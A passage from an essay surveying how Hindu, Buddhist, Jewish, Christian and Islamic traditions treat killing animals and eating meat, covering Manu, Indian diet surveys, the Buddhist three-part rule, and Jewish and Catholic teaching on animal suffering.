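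Some of the conflict disappears if the condemnations apply only to meat eaten for pleasure. Manu allows a man to eat meat if a priest has consecrated it or if his life is in danger. A man who craves meat may model an animal out of butter or flour and eat that. But verse 5.49 recommends giving up meat entirely, and a man who followed this advice and refused meat at a sacrifice would incur the penalty in 5.35.

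Scholars disagree about how the verses came to appear together. Ambedkar argues that those against meat either are exhortations without legal force or were added after the Brahmins had become vegetarian. The Indologist Ludwig Alsdorf, whose study appears in Bollee's *History of Vegetarianism and Cow Veneration in India*, thinks instead that an editor inserted verse 5.56 to soften the contradiction. The verse excuses alcohol and sex as well as meat, which suggests that it came from a different discussion. A reply in the same book proposes that 5.56 puts the whole discussion in the context of renunciation, the Brahmin's ideal way of life. On this reading, avoiding meat is admirable but not a duty for everyone.

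Alsdorf also describes a Hindu text that quotes Manu's list of edible animals and then explains that people may eat these animals but not kill them for food, since they can get meat without doing the killing themselves. He finds the same view among early Buddhists and Jains, which suggests that Jain rules on meat became stricter over time. Under Manu's verse 5.51, however, the buyer and the cook are as guilty as the butcher.

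### Devotion, purity and caste

Devotion to Vishnu helped spread the vegetarian ideal from ascetics to ordinary families. His devotees, called Vaishnavas, offer food to him before they eat it. In the Bhagavad Gita, Krishna, whom they worship as a form of Vishnu, asks for a leaf, a flower, fruit or water. Vaishnavas therefore generally do not offer meat, so households that eat only offered food do not eat meat. Other Hindus worship deities who accept meat, and some goddess temples still sacrifice goats.

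Purity is a separate motive, and it concerns the eater more than the animal. The Laws of Manu bans garlic, onions, leeks and mushrooms for "twice-born" men, those of the three upper classes, and says that a man who knowingly eats them becomes an outcast. Orthodox Hindus who avoid onions therefore do so to protect themselves, rather than to spare the plant as Jains do. Pew Research Center found that 21% of Hindus avoid root vegetables, but we can't tell from this figure how many do so for either reason.

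Ideas about purity also affect where vegetarians eat. In a Pew Research Center survey, 36% of vegetarian Hindus said they would eat in a restaurant that also serves meat, and 39% said they would eat in the home of a friend or neighbour who is not vegetarian. Among vegetarian Jains, the figures were 8% and 11%. Eating a vegetarian meal in such a restaurant kills no more animals than eating the same meal elsewhere, so concern for animals is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

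Because food can pollute, a family's diet affects its standing. The anthropologist R. S. Khare studied how Hindus in northern India handle food and, according to the magazine Open, concluded that what people eat marks their social position. Brahmins have traditionally been the model of strict vegetarianism, although those of Kashmir and Bengal eat meat or fish.

### What Indians eat

Most Indians are not vegetarian. In Pew's survey, 39% said they were, and another 42% avoided certain meats or ate no meat on certain days. Among Hindus, the share who called themselves vegetarian varied widely by region. It was 71% in the north, 61% in the centre and 57% in the west, but 30% in the south, 19% in the north-east and 18% in the east.

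Natrajan and Jacob (2018), in *‘Provincialising’ Vegetarianism*, analysed three older surveys with large samples. The table sets their results beside Pew's.

| Survey | Who counts as vegetarian | All | Hindus | Sikhs | Jains | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2019–20 | People who call themselves vegetarian | 39% | 44% | 59% | 92% | 8% |
| National Sample Survey, 2011–12 | People whose household reported no meat, fish or eggs for 30 days | 37% | 42% | 79% | 98% | 7% |
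| National Family Health Survey, 2005–06 | People who said they never eat meat, fish or eggs | 25% | 28% | 53% | 95% | 2% |
| India Human Development Survey, 2011–12 | People in households where nobody eats "non-vegetarian" food | 23% | – | – | – | – |

Much of the difference comes from the questions the surveys asked. Pew let people decide what "vegetarian" meant, so someone who eats eggs, or chicken at weddings, could say yes. Open's *The Disputed Ancestry of Taste* cites a 2006 poll in which 31% of Indians were vegetarian and another 9% were vegetarian except for eggs. Eggs explain only part of the gap, since counting egg-eaters as vegetarian would have raised the family health survey's figure from about 25% to 28%. The National Sample Survey's 30-day limit probably inflates its result, because a poor family that could not afford meat that month counts as vegetarian.

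The household question in the India Human Development Survey has the opposite effect, because a family with even one meat-eater counts as non-vegetarian. Indian couples often eat differently. In the family health survey, 12% of couples had a vegetarian wife and a meat-eating husband, while only 3% had a meat-eating wife and a vegetarian husband. In the 2006 poll, 31% of individuals were vegetarian, but only 21% of families were entirely vegetarian.

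Natrajan and Jacob estimate that no more than 30% of Indians are vegetarian, and more realistically close to 20%. They argue that people hide meat-eating from interviewers because vegetarianism is respectable. Their best evidence is about beef, since eating it can expose people to violence as well as disapproval. Estimates of beef consumption based on production are 2.7 times what households report, compared with 1.4 times for chicken and mutton. From the difference, they estimate that about 15% of Indians eat beef, twice the reported 7.5%.

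That calculation does little to lower the estimated number of vegetarians. Many people who hide that they eat beef probably admit to eating chicken, so they already count as meat-eaters, and the gap between production and household data for chicken is no larger than usual. An estimate of 25% to 30% seems safer than 20%. Even Indians who eat meat eat little of it. According to La Vie des idées' *In the Land of Vegetarians*, the average Indian eats about 60 grams of meat a week, compared with about 2 kilograms in North America. If 70% of Indians eat meat, that is roughly 85 grams a week per meat-eater.

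Religious doctrine predicts some of these diets poorly. Sikhism has no rule against meat, and its founder, Guru Nanak, rejected vegetarianism, yet most Sikhs are vegetarian. In the family health survey, 70% of Sikh women and 36% of Sikh men were vegetarian. Region can also matter more than caste. Among Scheduled Castes, the official category for groups once treated as untouchable, 74% were vegetarian in Punjab and 1% in West Bengal.

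### The caste criticism

Ambedkar argued that diet in India corresponds to rank. Brahmins eat no meat, other caste Hindus eat meat but not beef, and the people below them eat beef. His theory of how these ranks formed begins with Buddhism winning over a farming population that valued its cattle and resented the priests who slaughtered them. To recover their standing, Brahmins stopped sacrificing cows, then gave up meat altogether to outdo Buddhist monks, who could still eat it under certain conditions. Other Hindus imitated the Brahmins, but the poorest communities could not, because they depended on the flesh of cattle that had died naturally. Once the cow became sacred, eating beef was sacrilege, and other Hindus refused all contact with these communities.

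Ambedkar makes a reasonable case against the usual explanation that Hindus stopped eating meat because they came to believe in reincarnation. One Upanishad, an early philosophical scripture, teaches rebirth but recommends beef and rice to parents who want a learned son. His evidence about the Brahmins' motives is much weaker. The inscriptions he cites show roughly when killing a cow became a grave sin, but not why. He also dismisses as exhortations or late additions the verses in Manu that express concern for animals, which are some of the best evidence that Brahmins acted from conviction.

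Modern data support a link between diet and caste rank, though a looser one than in Ambedkar's scheme. Pew found that 53% of Hindus outside the officially disadvantaged castes were vegetarian, compared with 40% of those within them. In the India Human Development Survey, about a third of Brahmins lived in households where someone ate meat. In states where upper-caste Hindus are more often vegetarian, Scheduled Castes are too. Ambedkar's theory of imitation predicts this pattern, but a shared regional cuisine would also produce it.

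Later critics of caste object to vegetarianism as a public standard. The anti-caste writer Kancha Ilaiah contributed to *Beef, Brahmins, and Broken Men* (2020), an edition of Ambedkar's chapters whose introduction is titled "No Democracy Without Beef". Deccan Chronicle's *Vegetarianism minus the vegetarians* argues that Indian vegetarians merely avoid meat while consuming more dairy than meat-eaters do, and that upper castes impose their food habits on everyone else. For example, a landlord who turns away meat-eating tenants can keep Muslims and Dalits, as many people from the former untouchable castes call themselves, out of a neighbourhood while saving few animals.

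Defenders of ahimsa can accept all of this and still think it wrong to kill animals for food. Even if Brahmins gave up meat to compete for prestige, that would not show that animals don't mind dying. The ethic also does not depend on caste. The Kural, a classic Tamil work on how to live, has a chapter on *Non-Killing* that places it above all other virtues, including truthfulness, and does not mention social rank. A note in the *History of Vegetarianism* records that even Manu lists ahimsa as a duty of all four classes, whereas he bans onions only for the upper three.

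Some vegetarian Hindus are willing to share meals with people who eat meat. In southern India, 67% of vegetarian Hindus told Pew Research Center that they would eat at the home of a non-vegetarian friend or neighbour, compared with 39% of vegetarian Hindus nationally. Ambedkar thought that a difference in diet need not divide people. He argued that beef-eating created outcasts only because Brahmins had turned a matter of taste into a matter of religion.

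## Buddhist rules on killing and eating animals

Buddhism arose in northern India around the fifth century BCE, among the same kind of wandering ascetics as Jainism, and Buddhists too accept ahimsa. Monks, nuns and laypeople all undertake a first precept not to kill living beings, including animals. Yet most Buddhists eat meat, as do many monks. Early Buddhist teachers allowed this because they held that the intention behind an act is what makes it wrong, and a monk who eats what a villager gives him need not intend any animal's death. Buddhists have argued ever since about whether eating meat can be separated from killing in this way.

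### Killing and intention

In a discourse quoted in Access to Insight's *Intentional action*, the Buddha says, "Intention, I tell you, is kamma." Kamma is the word for karma in Pali, the language of the oldest complete Buddhist scriptures. *Seven: The Animal Chapter*, a modern commentary on part of the monks' code, explains how this applies to killing animals. A monk commits the full offence only if the animal is alive, he perceives it as alive, he wants it to die, he acts to kill it, and it dies. He does nothing wrong if he steps on bed bug eggs thinking they are specks of dirt, but he commits a minor offence if he stamps on a speck of dirt thinking it is an egg. In the Jain text described earlier, by contrast, a monk who carelessly treads on a beetle has caused injury.

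A Buddhist monk who kills an animal commits an offence whatever his motive, even if he acts out of pity for its suffering. Buddhist monks, like Jains, therefore have reason to refuse euthanasia. A monk can also break the rule by hinting that he wants an animal killed. One monk told a layman that he had a use for a certain calf's hide, and the layman killed the calf for him. The Buddha held that the monk had broken the rule even though he had given no order. A monk who kills an animal must confess it, while one who kills a human is expelled from the order.

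### The three-part rule

Early monks begged for their food and could not choose what people gave them. In *To Jīvaka*, a translation of the Jivaka Sutta, the physician Jivaka asks the Buddha about a rumour that he knowingly eats animals slaughtered for him. The Buddha calls it slander and says that a monk must refuse meat if he has seen, heard or suspected that someone killed the animal for him, but may otherwise eat it. He describes a monk who wishes all beings well and eats what his host serves without craving it or hoping for more. Jivaka agrees that such a monk intends no harm to anyone and eats blamelessly.

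The host is judged more strictly. Anyone who slaughters an animal for a monk does wrong in five ways: by sending for the animal, by causing it distress as it is led along with a rope around its neck, by ordering the slaughter, by causing it pain as it dies, and by giving the monk food he may not eat.

A story in the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, another early collection of discourses, shows how the rule applies to meat from a market. Siha, a general who has just left the Jains to follow the Buddha, invites the Buddha to a meal and sends a man to find "meat ready for sale". Jains run through the streets shouting that Siha has slaughtered an animal for the Buddha. Siha says he would never intentionally kill a living being, even to save his own life, and the Buddha eats the meal.

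The Buddha also refused to make vegetarianism compulsory. In the *Theravāda Vinayapiṭaka*, the monastic code that Buddhists in Sri Lanka and much of South-East Asia follow, his cousin Devadatta asks him to bind monks for life to five practices: living in the forest, eating only alms, wearing rags, sleeping under trees, and avoiding fish and meat. Devadatta expects a refusal and plans to use it to split the order, reasoning that "people esteem austerity". The Buddha answers that monks may live in the forest or near a village, as they wish, and repeats the three-part rule on meat. Devadatta leads 500 newly ordained monks away, but two senior disciples bring them back.

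The story of Devadatta counts against forcing monks to give up meat, but not against their choosing to. His opponents preserved the story, and some historians suspect that he was a strict forest ascetic whom they vilified. Orgyen Trinley Dorje, whom many Tibetans recognise as the 17th Karmapa, one of their highest lamas, accepts the traditional account of Devadatta and still advocates vegetarianism. In a talk described in Dakini Translations' *Compassion Not Competition* (2021), he names Devadatta as one of several vegetarian disciples of the Buddha, whose different motives led to different results.

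### The Mahayana case against meat

The Mahayana, a movement that may have begun in the first century BCE, placed compassion for others above a person's own liberation. Its ideal is the bodhisattva, who vows to become a Buddha for the sake of all beings. Most Buddhists in China, Korea, Japan and Tibet belong to the Mahayana.

The best-known Mahayana attack on meat is a chapter of the Lankavatara Sutra, which Barstow, in *The Faults of Meat*, dates to about the third or fourth century CE. In it, the Buddha says that over countless lives every creature has been one's parent, sibling or child. He says a bodhisattva should love each of them like an only child, and nobody would eat their own child. He adds that animals recognise meat-eaters by smell and flee in terror.

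Many of his other arguments concern the person eating the meat. He says that meat comes from semen and blood, smells like a corpse, spoils sleep, hinders meditation and leads to rebirth as a tiger or in hell. He also warns that traders pass off dog and donkey as mutton, and that monks who eat meat damage Buddhism's reputation because outsiders ask why they reject the diet of the ancient sages. Someone who cares only about animals could ignore most of these arguments, and the argument from kinship fails for anyone who doubts rebirth.

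The economic argument depends on neither assumption. In Barstow's translation, the Buddha says, "If someone gives up meat, then animals will not be killed." People mostly kill animals for money, so the buyer shares responsibility with the butcher.

The two main Mahayana scriptures on meat treat the older three-part rule differently. In the Lankavatara Sutra, the Buddha denies that he ever permitted meat, although the same chapter concedes that earlier texts allowed some as a step towards a full ban. In the Mahaparinirvana Sutra, he says he made the rule to help people give up meat gradually. Modern scholars generally think later authors wrote both works, but believers who take them as the Buddha's own words have good reason to treat the older permission as obsolete.

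### Emperor Wu and the Chinese monasteries

Emperor Wu of the Liang dynasty, who ruled southern China from 502 to 549, turned this argument into law. He took bodhisattva vows in 519 and soon afterwards banned monks and nuns from eating meat and drinking alcohol. Offenders had to return to lay life. South China Morning Post's *How Chinese Buddhist monks and nuns became vegetarians* dates the ban to 520, but the titles of an official named in the record suggest 522 or 523.

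Many monks already avoided meat except when they were ill, and experts on the monastic code objected to the ban because the code allowed meat. Emperor Wu questioned one of them, Sengbian, in front of an assembly. Wu asked who the butcher in the market kills for. Sengbian answered that he kills for the buyer, but that the buyer doesn't think of it that way. Wu asked how anyone in their right mind could fail to know it. Sengbian then admitted that he had eaten meat during an illness, believing that the animal had died naturally, and Wu pointed out that it came from a slaughterhouse. Wu won the argument, but few monks would have felt free to defeat an emperor in debate.

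Emperor Wu of Liang treated eating meat as killing. This was stricter than the Brahma's Net Sutra, one of his favourite texts and an influence on his version of the bodhisattva vows, which lists killing among ten grave offences and eating meat among 48 minor ones. Wu also had a political motive, since banning meat in monasteries gave him control over institutions that had long governed themselves. Vegetarianism outlasted his dynasty and became the norm for Chinese monastics. Many monks in Sri Lanka, South-East Asia and Tibet still eat meat under the three-part rule, which allows it if they have not seen, heard or suspected that the animal was killed for them.

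### Why Tibetans ate meat

Tibetans accepted the Lankavatara Sutra as the Buddha's own teaching, but most ate meat anyway. Few crops grow on the high plateau, and herders there live off yaks and sheep. According to *Food of Sinful Demons* (Barstow, 2017), many Tibetans don't consider a meal without meat a full meal. Tibetans also believed they needed meat to stay healthy. Many prefer yak to chicken or fish because killing one yak feeds a family for months.

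Vegetarianism was never the norm in Tibet, but in his dissertation Barstow traces debate about it back to at least the eleventh century. The Buddhist magazine Tricycle retells a folk tale that mocks the gap between what Buddhists teach and what they eat. A sheep, an ox and a goat stand outside a monastery where lamas are debating vegetarianism. The animals are moved by the lamas' compassion, but the monastery then has them slaughtered for lunch.

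Defenders of meat-eating relied on the three-part rule, arguing that they bought their meat in the market and had neither killed the animal nor asked a butcher to kill it. Shabkar, a wandering yogi and poet of the early nineteenth century, thought this was an evasion. In a passage quoted in Reading Religion's review of Barstow's *Food of Sinful Demons*, he describes "killers and buyers, working in dependence on each other", who together kill thousands of goats and sheep. He was answering people who lived near their butchers and could see how many animals died for their meat.

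Recent Tibetan Buddhist teachers have publicly promoted vegetarianism. On June 13, 2003, Khenpo Tsultrim Lodro, one of the most respected lamas in Tibet, asked a crowd at Larung Gar, a huge religious settlement in eastern Tibet, to mark a Buddhist holy day by giving up meat. In 2007, the Karmapa told monasteries of his school to stop cooking meat. The Dalai Lama encourages vegetarianism, but he went back to eating some meat on medical advice after an illness in the 1960s. His case gives some support to the old belief that Tibetans need meat, though doctors today would probably suggest other sources of protein first.

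### Japan's reversal

In Japan, the norm against eating meat weakened even though Buddhism remained strong. In 675, according to the chronicle *Nihon Shoki*, Emperor Tenmu forbade people to eat cattle, horses, dogs, monkeys and chickens from the fourth month of the year to the ninth. The ban coincided with the rice-growing season and did not cover deer or wild boar, the main game animals. Tenmu promoted Buddhism, but he probably also wanted to protect farm animals while farmers needed them.

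Later rulers issued more bans. Buddhist teaching and the Shinto belief that death and blood pollute together made eating four-legged animals shameful for much of the population. But people ate fish freely and counted whales as fish, which is part of the background to Japanese whaling. Some sold boar as "mountain whale", and the Suwa shrine issued permits that excused people for eating deer.

After 1868, a new government set out to make Japan as strong as the Western powers, and some reformers blamed the Japanese diet for weak bodies. In January 1872, the public learned that the emperor was eating beef. The next month, a group of ascetics who thought meat-eating was driving away the gods tried to force their way into the palace, and guards killed several of them. That spring, the government stopped punishing Buddhist clergy for eating meat or marrying. Most Japanese priests now do both, although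 Zen training monasteries still serve vegetarian food.

The state removed the taboo quickly, but people ate very little meat until incomes rose after the Second World War. Poverty was therefore part of the reason for the old diet, along with religion.

### Does the three-part rule allow supermarket meat?

A shopper who buys a chicken in a supermarket has not seen, heard or suspected that anyone killed it specifically for them, so on a literal reading the meat is allowed. Siha's meal is a close precedent, because he too bought meat that was already for sale. Laypeople have even more freedom than monks. According to a translators' note to another version of the *Jīvaka Sutta*, the lay precept forbids killing animals for food but not buying the meat of animals that are already dead.

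Critics reply that buying meat pays for the next killing. Suppose a shop orders 20 more chickens each time it sells 20. Only one purchase in 20 triggers an order, but buyers don't know whether theirs will, so each purchase adds 1/20 × 20 = 1 chicken on average. The true figure is somewhat lower, because when some people stop buying, prices fall and others buy more. Still, the farm kills birds for its customers as a group, which includes every shopper.

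A defender can accept this calculation but deny that it settles the question, since karma depends on intention. The monks' code seems to support this. A monk who sweeps a path carefully commits no offence if ants die, even if he knew that some might. Likewise, the shopper just wants dinner and would be equally happy if no chicken had died.

But other parts of the code are stricter. A monk may not use water he knows contains living creatures if the use will kill them, even if he has no wish to harm them. Unlike the sweeper, who is trying to spare the ants, most shoppers make no effort to avoid harming animals. The early discourses also tell lay followers not to trade in meat, so a Buddhist who buys it relies on someone else to do work that a good Buddhist should refuse.

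The two sides disagree mainly about whether people are responsible for deaths that they foresee but do not intend. The early texts clearly allow buying meat, so critics who rely on those texts alone have a weak case. They have a stronger argument if they consider the rule's purpose. A beggar who refuses meat may go hungry or insult a poor host, and his refusal does not save the animal, which is already dead. A shopper who could easily buy tofu instead would neither go hungry nor insult a host by refusing meat.

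### Life release

Many Buddhists also try to save captive animals by buying them and setting them free. The practice, called *fangsheng* in Chinese, is meant to earn merit, or good karma. The Brahma's Net Sutra recommends it because any animal may have been one's parent in a past life, which is also a reason the Lankavatara Sutra gives against eating meat. Tibetans often ransom a sheep or yak from slaughter and tie a ribbon to its ear so that nobody will kill it later.

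The results are worse when worshippers release wild animals in large numbers. Trappers catch birds to sell for release, and many die in nets and crowded cages. Some sellers recapture the survivors and sell them again. Buyers have put freshwater turtles in the sea and land tortoises in ponds, where they drown. Animals that survive can harm other animals. In 2015, Buddhists in England released hundreds of American lobsters and Dungeness crabs off Brighton, where neither species is native, and a court later fined two of the Buddhists.

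Early Buddhist teaching gives great weight to intention, and someone who frees a bird out of compassion has a good one. But the three-part rule gives a reason against ordering birds for release. A worshipper who orders 200 sparrows for a ceremony knows that someone will trap them for it, just as a monk may know that his host killed a goat for him. China's wildlife law now makes people liable for releases that damage ecosystems, and some Buddhist groups have switched to paying for the treatment of injured wild animals or releasing native fish with official advice.

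## Duties to animals in Judaism, Christianity and Islam

Jain and Buddhist teachers start from a rule against killing and then argue about exceptions, whereas Judaism, Christianity and Islam start from a permission to use animals. These three religions teach that God made and owns the animals, and that he lets people use and eat them within limits he sets. A person may normally eat a lamb, for example, but not torment it. Industrial farming is hard to judge by these rules because it produces food, which God allows, by methods that make animals suffer on a scale not foreseen in any scripture.

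### Dominion in Genesis

In Genesis, which Jews and Christians share, God gives humans permission to use animals in two stages. In 1:26–28, he makes humans in his image, gives them dominion over fish, birds, cattle and creeping things, and tells them to fill the earth and subdue it. In the next two verses he gives them seed-bearing plants and fruit to eat, and gives green plants to the animals, so the first humans rule over animals but have no permission to eat them. He permits meat only after the Flood, in 9:3–4, when he gives Noah's family every moving thing as food but forbids them to eat flesh with its blood, which he identifies with its life. The Qur'an also forbids blood, and both kosher and halal butchers drain it.

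Dominion can mean mastery, which lets people do as they like with animals, or stewardship, in which people hold animals in trust from God and must answer for their care. The plant diet supports stewardship, as does Genesis 2:15, where God puts Adam in the garden to work it and look after it. But the mastery reading also has support in the text, because the Hebrew verbs for "rule" and "subdue" are harsh, and other biblical writers use them for conquest.

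In 1967, the American historian Lynn White argued in the journal *Science* that Christian belief in human mastery over nature was a root of the environmental crisis. According to the teaching notes *Lynn White (Science, 1967)*, he started from the idea that people treat nature according to what they believe about their place in it. Western Christians believed that God had made nature for them, and White thought this belief shaped the science and technology that later gave them power over it. He predicted the crisis would get worse until people rejected the axiom that "nature has no reason for existence save to serve man". He did not reject Christianity altogether, and proposed Francis of Assisi as a patron saint for ecologists.

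Christian writers replied that White had misidentified the cause of the ecological crisis. *Dominion over nature*, an article in a journal of Christianity and science, argues that Christian thinkers since Augustine have encouraged stewardship and humility about what humans can do. Spencer, a theologian, traces the crisis to modernity and thinks the doctrine of creation is a good remedy because it puts God, rather than humans, at the centre.

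These replies defend Christian doctrine better than Christian conduct, since Christians may well have acted on a reading of Genesis that their theologians rejected. A different weakness in White's thesis is that he mainly blamed the Latin West, although Jews and Eastern Christians read the same verses, so the text alone cannot have been the cause.

The dispute also concerned nature as a whole more than individual animals. A steward can take good care of an estate's soil and species and still send every animal on it to slaughter. Believers need more detailed rules to know how a particular hen should live.

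### Jewish law on animal pain

Jewish law has the most developed rules of this kind. It forbids causing animals needless pain, which it calls *tza'ar ba'alei chayim*, "the suffering of living creatures". The Bible never states this prohibition in general terms. The rabbis of the Talmud, a compilation of early Jewish legal debate, derived it from commands to help a neighbour unload a collapsed donkey and to help load one. In a passage in *Tzaar Baali Chayim (Preventing Suffering of Animals)*, from Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the sage Rava observes that earlier rabbis treated unloading as the more pressing duty. He explains that only the animal being unloaded is suffering, and concludes that the Torah itself requires people to prevent animal suffering.

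Whether the rule comes from the Torah matters because Torah law overrides rules the rabbis added later. Another Talmudic passage, in Sefaria's *Tza'ar Ba'alei Chaim*, allows a person to put cushions and blankets under an animal on the Sabbath so it can climb out of the water. This makes the cushions unfit for their normal use, which the rabbis forbade on the Sabbath, but relieving the animal's pain takes precedence.

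In Jewish law, human need overrides the ban on causing animals pain. Medieval commentators asked how mourners could hamstring a dead king's animals if the ban came from the Torah, and answered that the honour of kings outweighed it. In the sixteenth century, Moses Isserles of Kraków, whose rulings guide most Ashkenazi Jews, held that the ban does not apply to anything people need for medicine or other purposes. He considered it legal to pluck quills from live geese, for example, but added that people avoid doing so because it is cruel.

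The owner of a large estate asked Yechezkel Landau, an eighteenth-century rabbi of Prague, whether he could shoot game in his own forests. As Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli religious college, explains, Landau replied that Jewish law bans causing animals pain but not killing them, and that the ban gives way to human benefit. He therefore did not consider it cruel to hunt for a living. But he condemned hunting for pleasure as cruelty, even though he did not think it broke the strict law.

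Judaism bans "unwarranted" cruelty to animals, but Jews may slaughter animals and experiment on them for valid reasons. Rabbi Goldin, answering readers in The Jewish Press (2021), therefore asks what makes cruelty unwarranted. If any benefit is enough to justify it, the ban hardly applies to farming, because almost everything a modern farm does to animals benefits someone, even if only by making eggs cheaper.

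In the best-known ruling, from 1982, Moshe Feinstein, the leading authority on Jewish law in America, considered farmers who kept calves short of iron to make their meat white. Tradition's *Unpacking the Iggerot*, an article on his rulings, reports that he found a better appearance was not a reasonable human need and that the farmers were breaking Torah law. J. David Bleich's chapter in Sefaria's *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol VI* accepts that the ban on causing animals pain generally yields to human benefit, at least if the benefit is substantial. But the buyer of white veal gains only its colour, because the meat of calves raised humanely is reportedly more tender and has more flavour.

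Feinstein's ruling shows that profit alone does not excuse cruelty, since white veal sold at a premium. The Israeli rabbi Eliezer Melamed makes the same point in *Animals Should Be Used, Not Abused*, where he writes that an owner may not hand over his dog to people who want to torture it, even for a million shekels. The argument for cheap food is harder to dismiss, because poor families need it.

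In *Methods of Raising Animals and Fowl for Food*, part of his guide to Jewish law, Melamed is lenient towards ordinary modern farming. He argues that the rabbis of farming communities know the animals and can best weigh their suffering against human benefit. An outsider, he says, may be as mistaken as a city-dweller who pities contented villagers for having no electricity. The comparison is weak because, unlike hens, villagers can say they are content. Rabbis in farming villages also live among people whose income depends on the rabbis' rulings. Melamed concedes that one could argue for stricter standards as moral sensitivity and economic conditions improve.

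The Rabbinical Assembly, which represents rabbis of the Conservative movement, revisited the question of veal because regulators and the industry had changed how farmers raise calves. Most observant Jews, however, have little choice about which farms their meat comes from. According to an essay on Sefaria, kosher meat comes from the same system as other meat because no kosher meat supplier raises its own livestock, which would not be commercially feasible.

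Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of British-ruled Palestine, went further and questioned meat-eating itself. In essays later published as *A Vision of Vegetarianism and Peace*, he took the plant diet in Genesis 1 as God's ideal and the permission to eat meat in Genesis 9 as a concession to human weakness. He thought the rules about meat, such as the Torah's command to cover a slaughtered bird's blood with earth, kept alive some shame at killing. He believed that in a better age people would give up meat willingly.

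But Kook opposed making vegetarianism a duty in his own time. He feared that people would be kind to animals to satisfy their consciences while continuing to mistreat one another. He even worried that someone who craved meat and saw no difference between humans and animals might eat a person. Kook died in 1935, before factory farming became common. His admirers can argue that the concession to eat meat never covered it, but he left no ruling to that effect.

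### Christian teaching from Aquinas to Leo XIV

Thomas Aquinas, the most influential Catholic theologian of the Middle Ages, thought animals had a much weaker claim on humans. He followed Aristotle in holding that plants exist for animals and animals for humans, so he thought that someone who kills another man's ox wrongs the owner, not the ox. He explained the Bible's rules against cruelty to animals mainly as a way to protect people, since someone who is cruel to animals may become cruel to humans. Kant later held much the same view.

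Aquinas accepted that animals feel pain and that it is natural to pity them. Critics ask why hurting animals should make anyone cruel unless their pain is already bad in itself, since chopping wood makes no one cruel. His focus on how cruelty affects people also has an odd implication for industrial farming. It gives a reason to object when slaughterhouse workers become hardened to suffering, but much less reason to object to an automated shed where thousands of hens suffer and no worker is present.

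Official Catholic teaching has moved some way from Aquinas. The American bishops' (USCCB) edition of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the Church's summary of doctrine, discusses animals in paragraphs 2415 to 2418, under the commandment against stealing. Paragraph 2415 states that human dominion over other creatures "is not absolute", because people must consider their neighbours, future generations and the integrity of creation. Paragraph 2416 calls animals God's creatures and says people owe them kindness, a duty to the animals themselves that Aquinas did not recognise.

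In the USCCB edition of the Catechism, paragraph 2417 allows people to use animals for food, clothing, work, leisure and reasonable medical experiments. Paragraph 2418 calls it "contrary to human dignity to cause animals to suffer or die needlessly", but also calls it unworthy to spend on animals money that should first go to relieving human misery. The objection to cruelty is again that it degrades people. As in Jewish law, much depends on what "needlessly" means. If a family can eat well without meat, a strict reader could conclude that most slaughter is needless, but 2417 treats food as a legitimate use and doesn't address whether people have alternatives.

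In *Laudato si’*, an encyclical on the environment, Pope Francis (2015) gave animals more weight. He criticised people for thinking of themselves as the earth's owners, entitled to plunder it. He denied that dominion justifies absolute power over other creatures, and taught that each has its own value in God's eyes. Yet he did not ask Catholics to give up meat. The clearest criticism of factory farming by a future pope came from Joseph Ratzinger, later Benedict XVI, in an interview published in English in 2002. He objected to force-feeding geese and to packing hens so tightly that they become caricatures of birds, and thought that treating living creatures as commodities conflicted with the Bible.

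The Vatican's recent statements mostly concern the environment. On November 19, 2025, Pope Leo XIV warned that people who do not see themselves as caretakers of creation end up destroying it (Wooden, 2025, *Believers must care for the poor and creation, pope says*). On September 2, 2026, the International Theological Commission, a Vatican advisory body, published *Prendersi cura della nostra Casa comune* ("Caring for our common home"), which describes humans as stewards and servants of creation. According to ZENIT's *A New Sin* (2026), the commission rejects both "predatory anthropocentrism", in which humans are absolute masters, and radical biocentrism, and proposes the idea of a "sin against creation and against the Creator".

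The commission asks people, especially in wealthy countries, to consume less and eat a healthy, environmentally responsible diet, according to McLellan (2026), who covers the Vatican for the *National Catholic Reporter*. Its texts are advisory and are not official Church teaching. A diet that is better for the planet may be worse for animals, since replacing beef with chicken usually cuts greenhouse-gas emissions but means killing many more animals.

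Catholics who want the Church to address farm animals directly are mostly working at the grassroots level. The St. Francis Institute for Animals offers Catholics resources that connect Church teaching with animal welfare (Miller, 2026, *Former Brooklynite Brings Catholic Teaching to Animal Protection Effort*). The Jesuit scholar Clooney praised James Robinson's book *Beyond Factory Farming* as a powerful contribution to the debate on food justice (2026, *From slaughterhouse to table?*).

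Protestants have no central authority, but some have campaigned against cruelty to animals for two centuries. William Wilberforce, the evangelical politician who fought the slave trade, helped found the first British society against such cruelty in 1824. Prior (2026) complains in *Why evangelicals should oppose the new farm bill's Save Our Bacon Act* that evangelicals have largely forgotten this history. The act would stop American states from setting standards for how farmers in other states raise livestock.

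Andrew Linzey, an Anglican priest and theologian, made the fullest Christian case that animals have claims of their own. He bases these claims on God's rights as creator, which he calls "theos-rights". He argues that animals belong to God and matter to him, so a person who abuses an animal wrongs both the animal and God. *Animal Theology* (1994) also reinterprets dominion through the example of Jesus, who used his power to serve the weak. On this view, human superiority gives people greater duties to animals and no licence to exploit them. Linzey concludes that Christians who can live without meat should do so.

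Critics point out that Jesus ate fish and helped his disciples catch it. Linzey replies that people in first-century Palestine may have needed fish to live, while most people in rich countries today do not. His case therefore depends on circumstances, but so does the Catechism's ban on needless suffering.

### Animals in the Qur'an and hadith

Islam is more direct than Genesis both in permitting humans to use animals and in describing animals as their kin. The Qur'an lists cattle among God's gifts, for warmth, transport and food, and Muslims sacrifice animals at Eid al-Adha. Scholars use the word *taskhir* for the way God has made other creatures serve humans. Verse 6:38 describes every animal on the earth and every bird as belonging to "communities like you", which God will gather to himself. Some commentators thought the likeness lay in God's care for each species, while others thought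 it lay in the animals' own worship. According to a hadith, or report of what Muhammad said and did, God will give a hornless sheep redress on the Day of Judgement from the horned one that butted it.

Other hadith describe God forgiving a person who climbed down a well to fetch water for a thirsty dog, and sending a woman to hell for locking up a cat until it starved. They also report that Muhammad forbade using live animals as targets, and told people who slaughter an animal to sharpen the knife and spare the animal pain.

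These reports apply to industrial farming only by analogy. A critic can compare a caged hen to the imprisoned cat, but a farmer can answer that the woman neither fed the cat nor let it find food, while a caged hen eats every day. The critic would then need to show that the woman was condemned for confining the cat as well as for starving it.

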